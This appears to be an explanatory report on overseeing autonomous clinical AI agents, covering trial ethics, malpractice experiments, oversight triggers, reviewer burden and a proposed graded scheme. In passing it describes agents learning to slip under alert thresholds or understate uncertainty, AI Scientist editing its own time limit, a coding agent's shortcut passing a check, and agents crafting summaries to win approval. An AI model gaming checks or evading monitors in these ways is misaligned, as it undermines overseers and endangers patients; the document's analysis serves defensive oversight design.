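| Who answers for harm | The doctor and often the hospital | The same, while a doctor makes the decision; unsettled when an agent acts alone |
| How a deviation ends | The doctor stops, or a trial or professional opinion turns against the treatment | The developer retrains, restricts or withdraws the system |

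Medicine's rules for formal trials carry over fairly well to AI. In *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials*, Nichol, Youssef and colleagues (2026) asked 14 experts how seven established principles of research ethics should apply to AI that works without a specialist's oversight. Their example was software that screens children with diabetes for eye disease. A trial is normally ethical only under equipoise, which means genuine uncertainty about which option is better. Most of the experts thought equipoise raised much the same questions for AI as for other medical interventions. The panel made recommendations on informed consent and comparison with existing care. The experts disagreed about how good the software had to be. Several asked whether wider screening would make up for less accurate diagnosis, and a few thought the software could be worthwhile without matching an ophthalmologist.

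Consent is harder outside a trial. A physician who proposes a dose of 12 units can explain why and let the patient refuse, but a patient who accepts treatment from an autonomous agent agrees in advance to whatever doses its policy chooses, including deviations nobody has anticipated.

### One policy, many patients

Suppose a clinician with 2,000 patients deviates from usual practice in 1% of cases, and each deviation adds 0.5 percentage points to the patient's risk of serious harm. The clinician deviates for 20 patients and causes an average of 0.1 extra serious harms. An AI system that treats a million patients with the same deviation rate and added risk deviates for 10,000 patients and causes an average of 50 extra serious harms.

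Five hundred such clinicians would also treat a million patients and cause 50 extra harms if they all shared the same bad idea, but that is unlikely. Suppose instead that a deviation is equally likely to raise or lower the risk by 0.5 points, and nobody knows which. If each clinician has a different idea, the good and bad ones mostly cancel out, and the net change is typically no more than two or three harms in either direction. If one policy is used for all million patients, the expected result is either 50 extra harms or 50 fewer. The average change is zero in both cases, but only the single policy carries a serious risk of large-scale harm.

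Clinicians are not fully independent either, because they train together and read the same guidelines. When national guidelines recommended compression stockings for stroke patients, hospitals across the country made the same mistake.

A change to an agent's policy is more like a change of guideline than one doctor's choice. Even if the agent has given an unusual dose only once, the same policy would treat every similar patient the same way. Guideline writers are expected to review the evidence and give reasons, and doctors can still depart from a guideline for a particular patient. An update to an autonomous agent takes effect without any doctor reading or agreeing to it, so it should need at least as much evidence as a new guideline.

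Agents also have one advantage over doctors, which is that their practice could change faster when new evidence appears. Doctors went on prescribing doxazosin for years after a trial linked it to heart problems, whereas a developer could within a day stop an agent from prescribing it.

### When care also produces general knowledge

The purpose test works fairly well for software that no longer changes. If its developers have finished training it and a hospital uses it only to treat patients, an odd recommendation counts as practice. But some medical software keeps learning from the patients it is used to treat. *The HALO Model*, which proposes a way of managing AI in hospitals, notes that developers often evaluate a system only once and that existing oversight was not designed for systems that keep learning.

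An insulin agent might learn over several days how strongly one patient responds to insulin. That learning is part of the patient's care. If the agent also uses the results to adjust doses for patients elsewhere, the same treatment helps produce general knowledge. The patient gains nothing from this second use, because their dose would have been the same without it. The updating also resembles the original training on patients' records, so anyone who counts that training as research has reason to count the updating as research too.

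The Belmont definition does not settle whether updating a neural network during treatment counts as research. According to Beauchamp and Saghai, the commissioners added the words "for the most part" to their definition of practice because they knew that some ordinary practice, such as vaccination and blood donation, benefits people other than the patient. Treatment that benefits others therefore does not become research unless it aims at general knowledge, by which the commissioners meant generalisations like those in scientific theories and laws. A neural network's updated parameters are not a theory, but they may determine the next million doses.

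An agent is most clearly doing research when it chooses a dose partly to see what happens. SOOPER, for example, earns extra reward in training for reaching situations where its predictions disagree. An insulin agent built this way would sometimes pick a dose for the information it yields, which is a research purpose even if the dose is ordinary. Developers write this purpose into the reward formula, where a reviewer can find it, and to that extent purpose is easier to check in an agent than in a doctor.

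If every learning system counted as research, hospitals would need committee approval, and often each patient's consent, to use software that might recommend only routine doses. If none did, a company could experiment on millions of patients and call it product improvement, much as Katz feared in 1973 that doctors would label their studies as therapy.

*How Should We Regulate Adaptive Machine Learning Systems In Medicine* (Mitchell, 2024) reports a proposal by Anthony Weiss, the chief medical officer of a Boston hospital, to supervise learning systems the way senior physicians supervise trainees. This supervision would apply whether or not anyone classifies the learning as research, and trainees earn independence gradually, as Doctronic's system is supposed to. But a senior physician oversees a few trainees whose habits change slowly, while a learning system may treat thousands of patients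 between reviews and may have changed since the physician came to trust it.

*The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI* (Sullivan, 2026) suggests setting obligations in advance for when a model changes, fails or performs worse for some groups of patients. It also argues for judging the whole course of care, not just the model's accuracy. A retrained insulin agent could predict glucose more accurately and still do harm if nurses received its new doses too late to plan the next glucose check.

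### The case for more latitude

Hospitals can observe an agent's deviations far better than a doctor's. They can log every dose, the information behind it and the probabilities the agent gave to the alternatives, and automatically compare each dose with recorded practice. Oversight of doctors, by contrast, depends on them recognising that they are doing something new, which many find difficult.

Investigators can also rerun an agent on the same patient's record, or change one laboratory result and see whether the dose changes. They cannot do this with a doctor, who now knows the outcome. However, a rerun shows only what the agent would have done, not how the patient would have responded to a different dose.

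Harm can be detected sooner in a larger sample. Suppose that serious harm follows usual treatment in 0.5% of cases and a certain deviation in 1%. An 80% chance of detecting this difference would require about 4,700 patients in each group. That is the number 470 clinicians could supply if each had 20 suitable patients and they all had the same idea. The AI system with a million patients has 10,000 suitable cases. If its developers randomly assigned half of them to usual treatment, they would probably detect the harm, and the deviation would cause about 25 extra harms instead of the 50 expected if all 10,000 patients received it.

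Logging alone would not achieve this, because an agent deviates for patients it classifies as unusual, and they may do worse or better than others whatever dose they receive. If the agent deviates in all 10,000 cases, its developers have a large sample but no fair comparison. The transplant registry had the same weakness. A trial of this kind is research, so giving the agent more freedom would also mean going through the review that medicine already requires.

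A developer can also withdraw a faulty version from every hospital at once. Liu and Liu propose planning for this with an "automation scope of practice", a record of what a system may do and under which conditions. If a condition is no longer met, the hospital would withhold, downgrade or suspend the action. For example, an insulin agent might go back to advising nurses if glucose readings stopped arriving on time. They acknowledge that others still need to test whether the scheme is practical and how it affects care.

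Withdrawal works best if every hospital runs the same version. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (Hatherley and Sparrow, 2023) points out that learning systems change over time and that copies at different sites come to differ. A dangerous habit might then develop at 3 hospitals out of 40, and the combined results could hide it. Developers can keep all the copies identical, which makes errors easier to find and withdraw, but then any error reaches all 40 hospitals.

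### The case for less latitude

Doctors earn their freedom to deviate through years of examinations and supervised work across many kinds of illness. This training is supposed to help them notice when an unusual treatment is going wrong, including in ways they weren't warned about. An agent has no licence, and its test results are weak evidence of how it will behave in situations the tests didn't cover. A doctor can also lose the right to practise. Nothing comparable deters an agent, although its developer may fear lawsuits and lost customers.

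It can also be hard to know why an agent chose a treatment. English courts expect an unusual treatment to have a logical basis. A doctor who gives 12 units of insulin might explain that 8 had no effect and that the patient barely responds to insulin, and a colleague could check both statements. GLUCOSE recommends a dose without giving a reason. A language model can write a convincing reason, but it may not describe the calculation that produced the dose.

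A second opinion is less useful when both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. When a hospital asks another doctor to check a strange prescription, that doctor may have different training and blind spots from the first. A second copy of an AI model tends to repeat the first copy's mistake, and a different company's model may too if both learned from similar records.

An agent's advantages mostly help after it has deviated, when people can trace the decision, count the results and withdraw the system. Its disadvantages make it harder to know beforehand whether the deviation is sensible. The case for letting an agent deviate is therefore stronger where harm appears quickly and people can reverse it. Glucose that drifts slightly too high may meet these conditions if someone is watching the readings. The CAST drugs would not have met them, because their harm was hidden and irreversible.

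### Liability for following or rejecting AI advice

As long as a doctor makes the final decision, malpractice law influences which of an agent's unusual recommendations reach patients. In 2019 the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen argued that it pushes doctors towards standard care. A doctor who gives the standard treatment is usually safe from liability, even if an AI system correctly advised something else, but risks liability by following unusual advice that harms the patient. They concluded that the safest use of medical AI is "as a confirmatory tool" (quoted in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*), though they recognised that a system used this way cannot improve on what doctors already do. Gerke repeated the advice in an interview with Medical Economics (2025), but said that jurors may come to see following AI as the reasonable choice.

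In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested how jurors might judge a doctor's response to AI advice. In March 2020 they recruited about 2,000 US adults, of whom 1,356 passed the inclusion checks. Each read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An approved AI system, in routine use at her hospital, recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg. Her doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed her in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

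Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the court appoints, while American juries choose between experts hired by each side. Higher scores in the table mean a more reasonable decision and so a lower risk of liability:

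| AI's advice | Doctor's choice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accept | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Unusual dose | Accept | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose | Reject | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose | Reject | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In 2020, following the AI system's advice raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the doctor gave. Giving the standard dose instead of the unusual one raised it by 0.68 points, whether or not the doctor followed the advice. Participants therefore gave weight to both the AI's advice and standard care, but more to the AI's advice. Doctors who rejected unusual advice and gave the standard dose were rated slightly lower than those who accepted it.

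By 2023 the AI system's support added only 0.42 points among US adults, though the question's wording had also changed slightly. None of the three later groups clearly distinguished between accepting and rejecting the unusual dose. The researchers could rule out a medium-sized difference but not a small one.

These results count against the claim that fear of juries must keep doctors from following unusual AI advice. They also suggest that liability would do little to keep doctors from following bad advice. The unusual dose was five times the standard one, and the main reasons participants had to trust it were that the system was approved and in routine use. Even so, German physicians found accepting it just as reasonable as accepting the standard dose.

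Real trials could turn out differently, because participants read a short story about a single case without hearing expert witnesses or discussing it with other jurors. Most malpractice claims also settle before they reach a jury. The experiments took the harm as given, so they don't measure how often unusual advice causes it. Tobia and colleagues note that a doctor who is confident that the advice would hurt the patient should reject it, whatever the legal incentive.

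Doctors can also be blamed for rejecting or missing a correct AI finding. In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, 1,334 US adults judged radiologists who had overlooked a brain bleed or a lung cancer. AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, reports that 72.9% held the radiologist liable for the missed bleed when an AI system had found it, compared with 50.0% when the system had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%.

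Participants judged the radiologist less harshly when they knew about the system's mistakes. When they learned that half of its alarms were false, the share who blamed the radiologist for missing the bleed that the AI had found fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a similar drop, from a half to a third, when both had missed the bleed and participants knew how often the system wrongly reported a scan as clear. Penn State reports that in a later experiment, mock jurors' opinions of the radiologist also depended on how AI fitted into the radiologist's work. Similar error rates would help a doctor who rejects a 12-unit dose, but they are hardest to obtain for unusual advice because so few patients have received it.

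Courts may come to rely less on custom. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many US courts follow, adopted a standard based on what a reasonable physician would do. UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care* explains that customary practice informs this standard but does not determine it. According to *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025), juries could sometimes find that a customary treatment falls short of contemporary standards, and evidence-based guidelines would carry more weight. States may adopt the change slowly or only in part, and many courts will keep relying on prevailing practice for now. Where courts adopt it, a doctor could defend following an unusual AI recommendation by pointing to good evidence, even if few colleagues would have done the same.

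These norms don't settle who is liable for harm when no doctor makes the decision. Gerke told Medical Economics (2025) that physicians and hospitals are liable under current US law, though their contracts with vendors can shift that liability. American courts have mostly hesitated to treat healthcare software as a product whose maker must pay for defects regardless of fault. The reason is apparently that a physician makes the final decision, which is not the case when an agent acts alone.

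Some companies accept the responsibility voluntarily. Digital Diagnostics, which makes an autonomous test for diabetic eye disease, carries malpractice insurance for the test and assumes liability for injuries that result from it. A developer that accepts liability has a financial reason to limit harmful deviations before they reach patients. A developer that passes the cost to hospitals by contract has less reason to do so, even though only the developer controls how the agent behaves.

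## What oversight should a deviation trigger?

Courts assign liability after a patient has been harmed. To prevent harm, a hospital has to decide in advance which of an agent's deviations someone must review, and how soon. It needs triggers, which are conditions under which an action requires a specified form of oversight.

Training can teach an agent to stop just short of any trigger for oversight. If an alert delays or cancels an action that would have earned reward, the agent will come to favour actions that earn nearly as much without setting off the alert. This can happen even if the agent has no internal representation of the alert rule.

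### Rare and unsupported actions

Statistical distance is the easiest trigger to automate. Suppose a hospital sets an alert for any insulin dose that clinicians gave to fewer than 5% of similar patients. In the earlier example, only 2% of patients received 8 units and none received 12, so both doses would set off the alert. Three doses of 4 units in successive hours would not, although they also total 12 units. Even a monitor that examined all three hours together might not flag them. Clinicians gave 4 units to 38% of patients, so if they chose independently each hour, that sequence would occur 5.5% of the time, which is still above the 5% threshold.

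Rarity is also a weak sign of danger. In the sepsis simulator that Alif and colleagues examined, a trigger based only on rarity would flag nearly half of the doctors' own cases.

Lack of support is a better trigger because it depends on how many results the records contain. A dose that 2% of patients received has 20 results in a database of 1,000 patients and 2,000 in a database of 100,000. But the count depends on which patients the hospital treats as similar, and a loose grouping makes almost any dose look well supported. The agent's own choices can also inflate the count. For example, a dose of 8 units could reach a threshold of 50 examples because the agent itself gave that dose to 30 of the patients. Hospitals can limit this by counting only patients whose outcomes somebody has checked. Neither trigger would have caught the CAST drugs, because doctors prescribed them routinely.

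### Severe and irreversible harm

A severity trigger depends on how bad the result would be if the agent were wrong. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment to assess the AI Clinician's safety. A list like this can catch a dangerous dose even when that dose is common in the records, but it can't catch a harm that nobody listed. A numerical limit also allows values just below it, so under GLUCOSE's cap of 10 units, an agent could still recommend 9.9 units every hour.

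A late review can't help if the damage is irreversible. Staff can correct an hour of slightly high glucose, but not brain damage from very low glucose. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* distinguishes drafting a set of orders for a clinician to approve from placing an order autonomously, and argues that human oversight is most meaningful before irreversible or high-consequence actions.

A series of reversible steps can still have an irreversible result. For example, a software agent might switch off a backup, which anyone could switch on again, and then delete a file that its permission rules still class as recoverable. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action. For the prompts to be reliable, the system would have to check the current state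 of the backup just before each action.

### Uncertainty, repetition and broken instructions

An agent's own uncertainty can reveal a problem that no rule covers, so some agents ask a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. But this trigger misses confident mistakes, and if asking for help lowers its reward, the agent will learn to report less uncertainty. Separate models that are not trained on the agent's reward give a more trustworthy measure of uncertainty. The hospital can send a dose for review when these models' predictions differ, though models that learned from the same records may all make the same mistake.

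Repetition shows that an agent has changed practice rather than made one odd choice. Developers can check for it before fifty patients receive 12 units by running a new version on last year's records and counting the patients who would have received that dose. A repetition trigger can't prevent a single disastrous action. It is also easy to avoid if it counts exact doses, because it would tally 11.5, 12 and 12.5 units separately. It works better if it counts ranges of doses and combines the results from every hospital.

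A conflict with an explicit instruction can trigger oversight without any statistics. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes how the company Sakana AI tested AI Scientist, its system for automating research. When experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A monitor that checked the experiments against the edited limit would have found nothing wrong, so the original instruction has to be stored where the agent cannot change it. This trigger also misses behavior that nobody thought to forbid, such as that of the simulated cars that blocked on-ramps to raise average speed.

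Several triggers are harder for an agent to avoid than one. For example, three insulin doses of 4 units each escape a trigger based on single doses, but not one based on the total over three hours. Random audits of actions that set off no trigger add protection because an agent cannot predict which actions the auditors will pick.

### What each response costs

Once an action meets a trigger, the possible responses differ mainly in how soon a person sees the case and how much the review delays treatment:

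| Response | When a person sees the case | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Logging with a sampled audit | Days or weeks later, if at all | Staff time for the sample |
| Notice with stated reasons | Around the time of the action | A few minutes' attention per case |
| Second opinion | Within minutes or hours | Another qualified reviewer |
| Prior approval | Before the action | Delay, even when the action is right |
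| Formal trial with research review | Before the trial, then as results arrive | Months or years, and many patients |
| Suspension with an incident report | Once somebody detects the fault | Every patient loses the agent's help |

A sampled audit is good at finding common faults. If a fault affects 1% of decisions, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one example. Reviewing that sample at five minutes per decision takes 25 hours. The same audit would probably miss a fault that affects one decision in 10,000.

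A model can easily give reasons for a deviation, but Passi and Singh warn that its account of its own reasoning can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. A notice is more useful if it gives facts a nurse can check, for example that two doses of 4 units have not lowered the patient's glucose.

Software can give a second opinion faster than a person can. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, uses an automated reviewer that blocks about 4% of the actions it checks. The reviewer sends its explanation back to the agent, which can often find a safer way to proceed, so only about 7% of conversations interrupt the user. But the agent also learns from the explanation what would get past the reviewer.

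If an agent needs approval before it deviates, the patient still needs treatment while it waits. An insulin agent could give 4 units, the highest well-supported dose, while a physician decides whether to approve 12. Suspending the agent requires staff who can still set doses themselves, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that people who oversee automated systems may lose such skills. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations decide beforehand what counts as an incident, who can stop the agent and who can demand its records.

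### The burden of review

Suppose an agent makes 100,000 decisions a day, of which 100 are harmful deviations. A detector catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

- true alerts: 0.90 × 100 = 90
- false alerts: 0.02 × 99,900 = 1,998
- total: 2,088 alerts, of which about 4% are real

Reviewing the alerts at five minutes each takes 174 hours, or a full day's work for 22 people. Ten harmful deviations still trigger no alert.

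Making the detector more sensitive would help less than reducing its false alarms. Catching 99% of harmful deviations instead of 90% would add only nine true alerts. Halving the false-alarm rate to 1% would remove 999 alerts and save reviewers 83 hours a day, which they could spend on the remaining cases.

Five minutes may not be enough to review an alert. Passi and Singh describe a study of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which had to find the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and their 7,230-word log would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. If every alert required that much reading, 2,088 alerts would take 1,044 hours.

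### How well people review

Hospital prescribing software has long warned doctors about doses, allergies and drug interactions. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. For dose alerts, the range was 82% to 96.8%.

Doctors can have a high override rate without being careless, since many alerts are irrelevant. In one intensive-care study, doctors overrode 93% of dose alerts, and reviewers judged 88.8% of those overrides appropriate. By that judgment, doctors wrongly overrode about one alert in ten. In all five studies that examined harm, inappropriate overrides were associated with more adverse drug events. The most common reasons doctors gave for overriding were "will monitor" and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. These reasons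 may be true, but doctors can easily give them without thinking.

The number of alerts seems to matter. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those with fewer than ten. The evidence is partly self-reported, so it can't establish the cause. But each of the 22 reviewers in the example would face about 95 alerts a shift, and limiting each reviewer to 20 would take 104 reviewers.

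Another risk is that people reviewing an AI system's advice will defer to it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers.

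Training doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. After adjustment, that group's diagnostic accuracy was 14 percentage points lower than the other group's.

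Physicians did better in a simulated intensive-care ward. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) asked 38 physicians to set doses of fluid and vasopressor for a mannequin with sepsis, then showed them recommendations that the researchers had written but presented as an AI's. The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations from reaching the patient, or 92% counting cases in which they asked for senior help. They also said they would stop 29% of the safe ones. A member of the research team, playing a nurse, tried to talk them out of their decisions and succeeded only 5% of the time.

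The simulation probably made unsafe doses easier to catch, because they were extreme, physicians had no time pressure, and they recorded their own dose before seeing the recommendation. A third of the recommendations were unsafe, compared with 4% of the alerts in the example. If reviewers still matched the simulation's rates, they would stop 75 of the 90 harmful deviations, along with 579 harmless actions.

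Recording one's own dose first is an easy precaution that hospitals could copy. Explanations may help less. In the simulation, physicians spent no more time looking at the explanations when the recommendation was unsafe, and they did not go back to the patient's chart. Advice that leaves more for the reviewer to work out is not necessarily better either. In Sivaraman and colleagues' experiment, physicians who saw a plain recommendation chose an optimal sepsis treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 42.9% for those who received a less prescriptive form of advice.

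Reviewers of software agents face similar problems. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with how agents handled files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the 105, users had allowed the agent to act without asking, because they could otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 of the 105, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

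Automated checks may catch more dangerous commands than human reviewers do. *Approval is not oversight*, an article by the software vendor Unless, quotes figures from Anthropic's announcement about its coding agent, Claude Code. Users approved 97% of permission prompts and caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while an automated check caught 89%. Anthropic makes the automated check, and a full comparison would also include how many harmless commands the users and the check each blocked. Still, a gap that wide suggests that software should do the first screening.

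### Auditing, monitoring and steering in a laboratory

Reviewers who check only the result can miss a deviation. Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare the speed of fruit flies with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those figures, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly was typical, so the answer fell within the permitted error and passed. The researchers found the shortcut only when they audited the steps.

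Monitoring during a task was more practical when researchers knew which signs to watch. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so a plot of their positions quickly shows whether the agent is analysing the right data. But if the agent moves data between two programming languages that number frames differently, every label can shift by one frame and the plot will still look plausible. A hospital would similarly need to choose a few measurements that would reveal a faulty dose, and accept that some faults would not change those measurements.

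The researchers also argued about steering, or how much of the method to specify before an agent starts. Detailed instructions left less room for mistakes, but might specify so much of the science that the test no longer measured the agent's ability. In a small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions. For a hospital, detailed instructions also make a deviation easier to recognise.

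### A proposed graded scheme

Parts of a graded approach already exist. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes software that sorts actions by reversibility and impact, blocking some, automatically allowing low-risk ones and sending the rest to a person. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* would let agents do low-risk work, such as monitoring laboratory values, without approval. But *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* notes that existing frameworks do not clearly define how human oversight should increase with autonomy.

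The following scheme is a proposal. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Deviation | Required response |
|---|---|
| Supported by enough recorded results, and reversible | Log it and audit a random sample |
| Rare but documented | Notify the responsible clinician, with reasons that can be checked |
| Unsupported or irreversible | Obtain a clinician's approval first |
| Repeated across patients, or planned as a new policy | Conduct a formal study with research review |
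| Unexplained | Suspend the agent and file an incident report |

If a deviation fits more than one row, the lowest one applies. High severity or uncertainty can move an action to a stricter row, but low uncertainty can never move it to a looser one. An action that conflicts with an explicit instruction needs approval from someone with authority over that instruction. If the agent has already acted without that approval, the hospital treats the action as unexplained.

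"Unexplained" needs a definition too, because a neural network's decisions can rarely be fully explained. A deviation could count as unexplained if the stated facts are false, if small irrelevant changes to the record alter the dose, or if investigators cannot find any clinical reason for it. "Repeated" applies to deviations in the second and third rows, because a hospital could hardly run a trial of every well-supported change in how often clinicians use a dose. Each hospital would have to set numerical thresholds before using the agent, and these would have to be clearer than the surgical policies that Cousins and colleagues reviewed.

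Approval should be explicit, informed and specific to the case, which is the standard Liu and Liu set for AI-prepared orders. The hospital's own software should write the summary the clinician sees. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to exploit reviewers with harmless-looking summaries. An agent trained to win approval could also learn to write such summaries.

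### Three doses under the scheme

Suppose the insulin agent proposes 4, 8 or 12 units for a patient like those in the earlier example, on a ward where nurses check glucose every hour and can treat a drop quickly.

The records contain 380 similar patients who received 4 units, so the agent can give this dose and log it. The audit would look at whole days as well as single doses, to catch an agent that always chooses 4 units where clinicians would alternate between 2 and 4.

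Only 20 patients received **8 units**, so the agent notifies the nurse and physician before giving the dose. The notice lists the previous doses, the glucose readings and the number of precedents, and the nurse schedules an extra glucose check. The same dose would need approval on a ward where nobody would check the patient until morning, because a dangerous drop in glucose could do permanent damage before anyone noticed.

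Suppose an agent proposes 12 units of insulin, a dose that no similar patient received. The physician should write down the dose he or she would give before seeing the agent's proposal, and then decide. If the agent misread a glucose value, the hospital should suspend the agent until developers know how many other patients the error affected.

If developers find that a new version would have proposed 12 units for 300 patients last year, they should propose a trial that gives 12 units to some similar patients and usual treatment to others. Approving the dose separately for each patient would expose many patients to it without a comparison group.

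### The case for tighter limits

Some doctors think the first two rows allow too much. Philip Bernard, who chairs a Texas Medical Association committee on health technology and AI, wants a physician "actively engaged" in any kind of clinical decision, according to the association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. Reviewing all 100,000 decisions in the example would take 8,333 hours a day, or more than 1,000 full-time reviewers, and might not be safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulated reviewers who tire as requests accumulate, and found that sending them more cases can make the outcome worse. It did not test this on people.

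Bernard could reply that a hospital without enough reviewers should not let an agent make 100,000 decisions a day. That reply is right about prior approval. If clinicians can't properly review the proposals for unsupported doses, the agent should stay with supported doses, and the hospital should not lower its standard of review to clear the queue.

The scheme also allows some harm. Suppose one in ten of the 2,088 alerts concerns an unsupported or irreversible action, and that these include half of the 90 harmful deviations the detector catches. Clinicians would then have 209 cases to approve or reject, about 22% of them harmful. This would take 17 hours a day instead of 174. The other 45 harmful deviations would go ahead without prior approval. That is acceptable only if staff can detect and reverse the harm, so a hospital should demand evidence that they can before it puts an action in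 the first row.

A deeper worry is that approval will become a formality. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that developers judge agents largely by speed and accuracy, and leave users to approve repeated prompts they no longer read closely. A hospital could measure this by mixing invented bad proposals with real ones and counting how many of the invented ones reviewers stop. It would need safeguards to keep the invented doses from reaching patients. If reviewers missed too many, the hospital would have to reduce their workload or withdraw the agent's permission to propose such doses.

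### The case for looser limits

Others would object that clinicians may reject advice that is better than their own judgment. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Requiring a physician's approval could therefore lose much of the model's benefit.

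That trial tested diagnosis on paper, and an advantage in one task doesn't guarantee one in another. In Sivaraman and colleagues' complex sepsis cases, physicians who saw the program's recommendations made far better choices than they would have by always following them. An agent's permission to act alone should therefore depend on its results for that kind of decision. The AMA seems to accept this in principle. Bruce (2026), in *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*, reports on a framework the association released in October.

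Under the scheme, an action could move to a row with looser oversight if new evidence supported it. If a trial showed that 12 units was safe and effective for a defined group of patients, the dose would become supported for that group, and the agent could give it with only a log entry as long as staff could reverse any harm. Utah's phases loosen review for a whole system, whereas this scheme would loosen it for one kind of action at a time. A change control plan could specify the required evidence in advance.

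Patients can still die because of the delay when the agent is right and the clinicians are wrong. In 1988, a cardiologist might well have refused an agent's proposal to withhold flecainide after a heart attack. But an agent that proposed this for one such patient would have proposed it for all of them, so the scheme would have required a trial comparing the drug with no drug. CAST, which made that comparison, took 22 months.
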